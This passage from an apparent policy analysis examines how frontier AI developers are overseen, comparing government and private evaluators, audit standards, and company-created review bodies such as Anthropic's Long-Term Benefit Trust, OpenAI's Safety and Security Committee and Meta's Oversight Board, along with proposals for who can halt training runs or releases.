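Just as a developer can replace a private auditor, a president can replace the head of a government one, sometimes within days. Ball writes that in 2026 the administration hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing centre, then fired him within a few days. Its other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period when the government most needed advice, and couldn't communicate with other agencies.

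Government evaluators also need experts, who mostly work for the companies, and computing power, which the companies mostly own. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A legal right to enter a developer's offices doesn't help much if nobody on the team can understand what they find. Hatheway also objected to an early plan for federal vetting because company executives would help design it and a bad review wouldn't necessarily stop a release.

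Private auditors have some of the same shortages, but they can pay more than a government and can keep working when an administration loses interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an intermediary between auditors and developers that would accredit evaluators and handle their funding. This would make it resemble the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, with some of the functions that California has given to a state agency. The Federation objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. That overlooks government institutes, though these too have mostly depended on voluntary access.

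Government and private evaluators are most valuable together because they tend to fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose a government team inside a developer would find 60% of serious faults, but there is a 30% chance that an administration has stopped its work. On average, it would expose 42% of the faults. A private auditor that finds 40% and reports three-quarters of those would expose 30%. Together they would expose 59% if their failures are unrelated, but less if they use similar tests. Still, a second evaluator with a different funder can help more than extra legal protection for the first.

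### Who writes the standards

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. The main complaint of TechNet, a technology industry group, was that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Another critic told a committee that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then tightened the rules on auditors and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. They made these amendments at the request of the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor under the Act.

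*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment because it can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But the group also warns that evaluations that measure what they are supposed to are very hard to design. People disagree about which risks matter most, and assessors can't foresee every way customers will use a model. Independence rules don't solve these problems. An auditor with no ties to the developer can still run a bad test in good faith, and a law requiring the test would give the result more authority than it deserved.

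A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), argues that this uncertainty is a reason to start with laws that generate evidence. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and lets the government check what they disclose. It concedes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system. For now the state relies more on trusting companies than on checking them, since SB 53's disclosure duties began in January 2026 but even the faster timetable for official auditors runs to the end of 2027.

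Developers are bound to have some influence on the standards, because they know the most about the systems. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Including competitors may help, since one company's engineers can point out when another's proposal is self-serving, but it helps less when every company would benefit from an easier test.

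Some people who write about the rules also move between the organisations involved. One of the Carnegie report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and gave the company's response to California's November recommendations. Another now works at the state's emergency services office, which would investigate after a shutdown, and Ball advised on the report before he joined OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, and none shows that its advice was biased. But SB 813 and AB 1405 set conflict-of-interest rules only for auditors, and even the most independent auditor would have to apply a standard written to suit developers.

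## When developers create their own review boards

An auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a lot depends on who inside the company can stop managers from ignoring or rewriting it. A few technology companies have created boards or trusts that oversee them and can constrain their managers.

### Why a company would restrain itself

In the basic delegation model, a creator tolerates a body's bias because the body knows more than the creator does. That reason mostly doesn't apply when a developer creates its own review board, because managers normally know more about their AI models than outside reviewers do. Staff might still tell the board things that nobody tells the chief executive, but that alone wouldn't justify giving the board power over releases.

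A better reason for a developer to create its own board is to bind whoever runs the company later. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the thinking behind a trust they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws and norms did not yet constrain the companies building it, so they wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while it made profits. Founders worry about a future chief executive, or investors who want faster growth, much as a government worries about losing an election.

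A board can also help a company win over customers, recruit researchers who care about safety, and persuade legislators that they don't need to act. In a lawsuit, the company could cite the board's approval as evidence that it took care. These benefits depend on outsiders believing that the board makes a difference.

Suppose a company gains 2 units of benefit from being trusted each time it releases a model. A board would object to 5% of a careful company's models and 40% of a careless company's. The table shows what happens as each objection does more damage to the company.

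| Cost of each objection | Careful company's expected cost | Careless company's expected cost | Who sets up a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (advice that is embarrassing to ignore) | 0.05 | 0.40 | Both |
| 10 (an objection that is hard to override) | 0.50 | 4.00 | Careful company only |
| 50 (a veto with no way out) | 2.50 | 20.00 | Neither |

Outsiders learn little from an advisory board, because a careless company could set one up too. A board whose objections cost the company between 5 and 40 shows that the company is careful. If they cost more than 40, even a careful company does better without a board. A voluntary board can be only as strong as its creator will accept, which is why companies usually keep some way to escape its control. A government can impose a stronger body by law.

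### Two boards that went too far for their companies

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) draw on experience to argue for a way out. They study "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They know of only three companies whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much, hurting both investors and their own cause. This adds to the usual worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

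When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably wasn't the only cause, since investors also disliked Unilever's attempt in January 2022 to buy a consumer health business.

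OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated him. All but one of the original directors left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them, but at the time the board told the public little more than that he had not been consistently candid with it. If the board had had documents to show employees, more of them might have supported it.

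Fried and Reiter conclude that giving investors a "kill switch" to remove guardians reduces the danger but makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They expect few companies to choose guardians without a kill switch. Two failures are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's directors had settled their differences with Unilever privately for about two decades. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

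Fried and Reiter's other objection applies to careful boards too. If only one company has guardians, its rivals can take the business it turns down. Suppose its board blocks a risky product that ten large customers wanted, and eight of them buy something equally risky elsewhere. The company loses all ten contracts, but the risk falls by only a fifth. A law that covered every developer would avoid this.

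### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust elects directors, who supervise the chief executive, but it doesn't review models. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust holds one special share with no economic rights. The share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, but carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

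Anthropic chose the first trustees, but trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. They serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Morley and colleagues, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information. The company must also warn trustees before certain major actions, which helps because they can't ask about something they don't know about. These actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

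The Trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026. One of them resigned in May, and by early October the Trust still hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops points out that the chief executive could break a tie, though directors don't always side with whoever elected them.

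The structure adopted for the share sale gives the founders a say over the Trust's majority on the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, whose vote could break a tie. The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to the appointment or removal of that seventh director.

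The rule for overriding the trustees has also changed. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the unpublished trust agreement might leave the Trust with no real power. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026.

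Since the listing, the seven co-founders have jointly controlled a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is now better protected from the stock market than from the managers it is supposed to check. The employees' special votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so they may care less about the share price than most shareholders do, but they still work for the founders.

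The founders' control ends if enough of them leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once their voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of leaving every year, the number remaining would have an 11% chance of falling below three within five years and a 54% chance within ten.

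As the insulation models would predict, the founders keep control while they are in charge and leave a stronger Trust to restrain their successors. That stronger Trust may come too late, because thezvi expects the founders to still be in control when the powerful AI that Anthropic anticipates arrives. In the same post, thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One of its trustees is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose expertise is better suited to assessing Anthropic's economic effects than to testing its models.

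Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and that public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the Trust. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in stock. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so losing a tenth of a quarter's revenue to a safety delay would cost it $1.7 billion. Directors elected by the Trust have the votes to accept such a loss if they hold all four seats, but they haven't yet faced that choice in public.

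### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can also require safety measures instead of halting the release. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints every director of the company.

OpenAI agreed to these terms in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over its restructuring because it began as a non-profit. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings, but can't be a director of the company. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

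A company can abolish an ordinary board committee with one vote. OpenAI would have to deal with the attorneys general of two states, which makes its committee harder to remove than one that rests only on a company's own promise. But both attorneys general are elected, and a future one might be less interested in enforcing the agreement.

The committee's weakness is that its members aren't very separate from the company. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Fried, who told her that Altman had chosen the current board, doesn't expect it to do anything drastic soon. He worries that its successors could be as unconstrained as the directors of 2023. The opposite risk is that members who also answer for the company's results may be reluctant to use the committee's veto.

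The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. After the restructuring, it held a stake of about 26%, worth around $130 billion at the time. A halt that reduced the share price by 5% would cost it $6.5 billion. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. The Foundation can afford the loss, and its money is for charity, but its directors would have to weigh a visible loss of funds for their own programmes against a danger that might never happen.

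A public offering would make that cost visible every day. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Fried was speculating, but such a request is the most likely way for the committee to lose power. OpenAI would have to make the request openly, and the attorneys general could refuse.

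### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, gets its best protection from how it is funded. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so the company couldn't take the money back if it disliked a ruling. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them select the other early members. The board then took over the search for new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

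The board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up are binding unless following them would break the law. Its recommendations on wider policy are only advice, though Meta has promised to respond publicly. This division probably explains why Meta was willing to give it so much independence. A ruling on one post costs the company almost nothing, whereas a halt to an AI model could cost billions. The board has no power over the release of Meta's models, and it depends on Meta for more money when its funds run low.

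| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | The Foundation's board | The board proposes members; trustees chosen by Meta appoint them |
| Removal | Other trustees can decline to renew a one-year term | The Foundation's board | The trustees, but not over a ruling |
| Money | Company resources, under an agreement | The Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | A trust that Meta can't take back |
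| Information | Broad right to ask, with exceptions | Chair observes the company's board | What Meta supplies for each case |
| Binding power | Elects most directors | Can halt a release | Can reverse decisions on posts |
| Company's way out | Founders and employees voting together | New terms with the attorneys general | Not providing more money |

None of the three bodies would score well in every row. The body with the most power over models has the least independent membership. Another has the most secure funding but no power over models.

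### Three boards that ended or broke up

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google said the council couldn't work as intended in the current environment. The council never met, so we can't infer from its closure how Google would have treated its advice. The problem was its membership, because Google had picked every member itself and each choice looked like a statement by the company.

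In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers to scrutinise its health business. The panel published annual reports and commissioned outside checks of the business's security. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its main health app would move to Google, and that the panel would probably not suit a global operation. This suggests that a board tied to one business unit can disappear without anyone setting out to remove it. A contract could prevent this by binding whichever company takes over the work. The panel had warned that year that DeepMind could gain too much monopoly power, but the reorganisation had obvious commercial reasons, so the case is weak evidence of retaliation.

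Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones to protect schools. Nine members resigned in June, saying the company had failed to embrace the values they had tried to instil, and Axon paused the project.

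Axon's board therefore had some influence, both when the company agreed with it and when its members left. The drones also caused a public outcry, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Members can resign only once, and the company can then replace them with people who are less likely to object.

### What companies have put in writing

A developer creating its own review board has to decide the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making process and resources. These choices affect one another. A board that only comments on general policy can meet a few times a year, but one that approves releases needs staff, quick access to test results and members available at short notice. An internal committee gets information more easily than a separate trust or foundation, but is also easier to abolish. Members with industry experience will understand the evidence better,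 but are more likely to have friends or former colleagues at the company.

Most developers have left much of this open. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

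| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk governance, median score | 20% |
| Risk governance, if one company adopted the best practice found on each criterion | 75% |
| Executive risk officer, median score | 0% |
| Executive risk officer, highest score (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Companies scoring 0% on internal audit | 7 of 12 |

G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a role similar to a risk officer, and the other eight companies scored zero. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, which matters because a board can't enforce a framework very well if managers can rewrite it first.

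These scores involved judgement, and they measure what companies had written down by December 2025, not what they did. A company might have a capable audit team that its framework doesn't mention, or an impressive job title that carries little authority. The gap between 20% and 75% in governance is still informative, because every practice behind the higher figure already appeared in at least one company's framework. Companies don't need new science to name a risk officer or give internal auditors a role. The independent board committee called for in the White House accord would fill part of this gap.

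### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a simple test of whether such a body is independent: "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Anthropic's Trust does fairly well on removal as long as the founders and employees don't interfere with it. OpenAI's committee does worse, because most of the Foundation directors who can remove its members also sit on the company's board. Meta's board does well on both parts, but the test doesn't measure whether a body has power over anything important.

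In the same paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to say who, inside and outside the company, can stop a project. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop projects that someone has used or tested. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge. They prefer this to counting stopped projects, because a board that rarely stops anything may be weak or may have persuaded managers before a stop was needed.

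One proposal would put a supervisor inside each developer, with the same access as an employee. The supervisor would have more power than the embedded evaluators of 2026 because it could halt a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the chief executive couldn't dismiss whoever held the power to halt these actions.

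One of the paper's analogies is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station can hold the launch. That works when each station checks something definite, such as fuel pressure, but it would work less well for a board judging whether an AI model is safe enough. If each of ten members wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, independently of the others, and any one of them could stop a release, the board would block about 40% of safe models. A company would be unlikely to set up such a board voluntarily, but it might accept one if each member could object only on a specific ground, such as a failed security test.

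Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking for little at first. A company would begin by publishing who holds each power and who can override them, which it can do alone and without slowing down. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop the company, and a law would then make that arrangement last. They point out that banking supervision in New York also began by agreement, when a clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them.

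But the clearing house could punish a bank that failed its examination, whereas a developer that publishes an unflattering chart of its own powers risks only embarrassment. The careless company in the earlier example could tolerate that too. Publication would be more useful if outsiders could check what the developer published. An independent team could test the stop by ordering an unannounced halt to a minor training run and timing how long staff took to obey. A successful drill would show that the order reached the right people and that the controls worked, but not that managers would comply if a halt meant giving up a major release.
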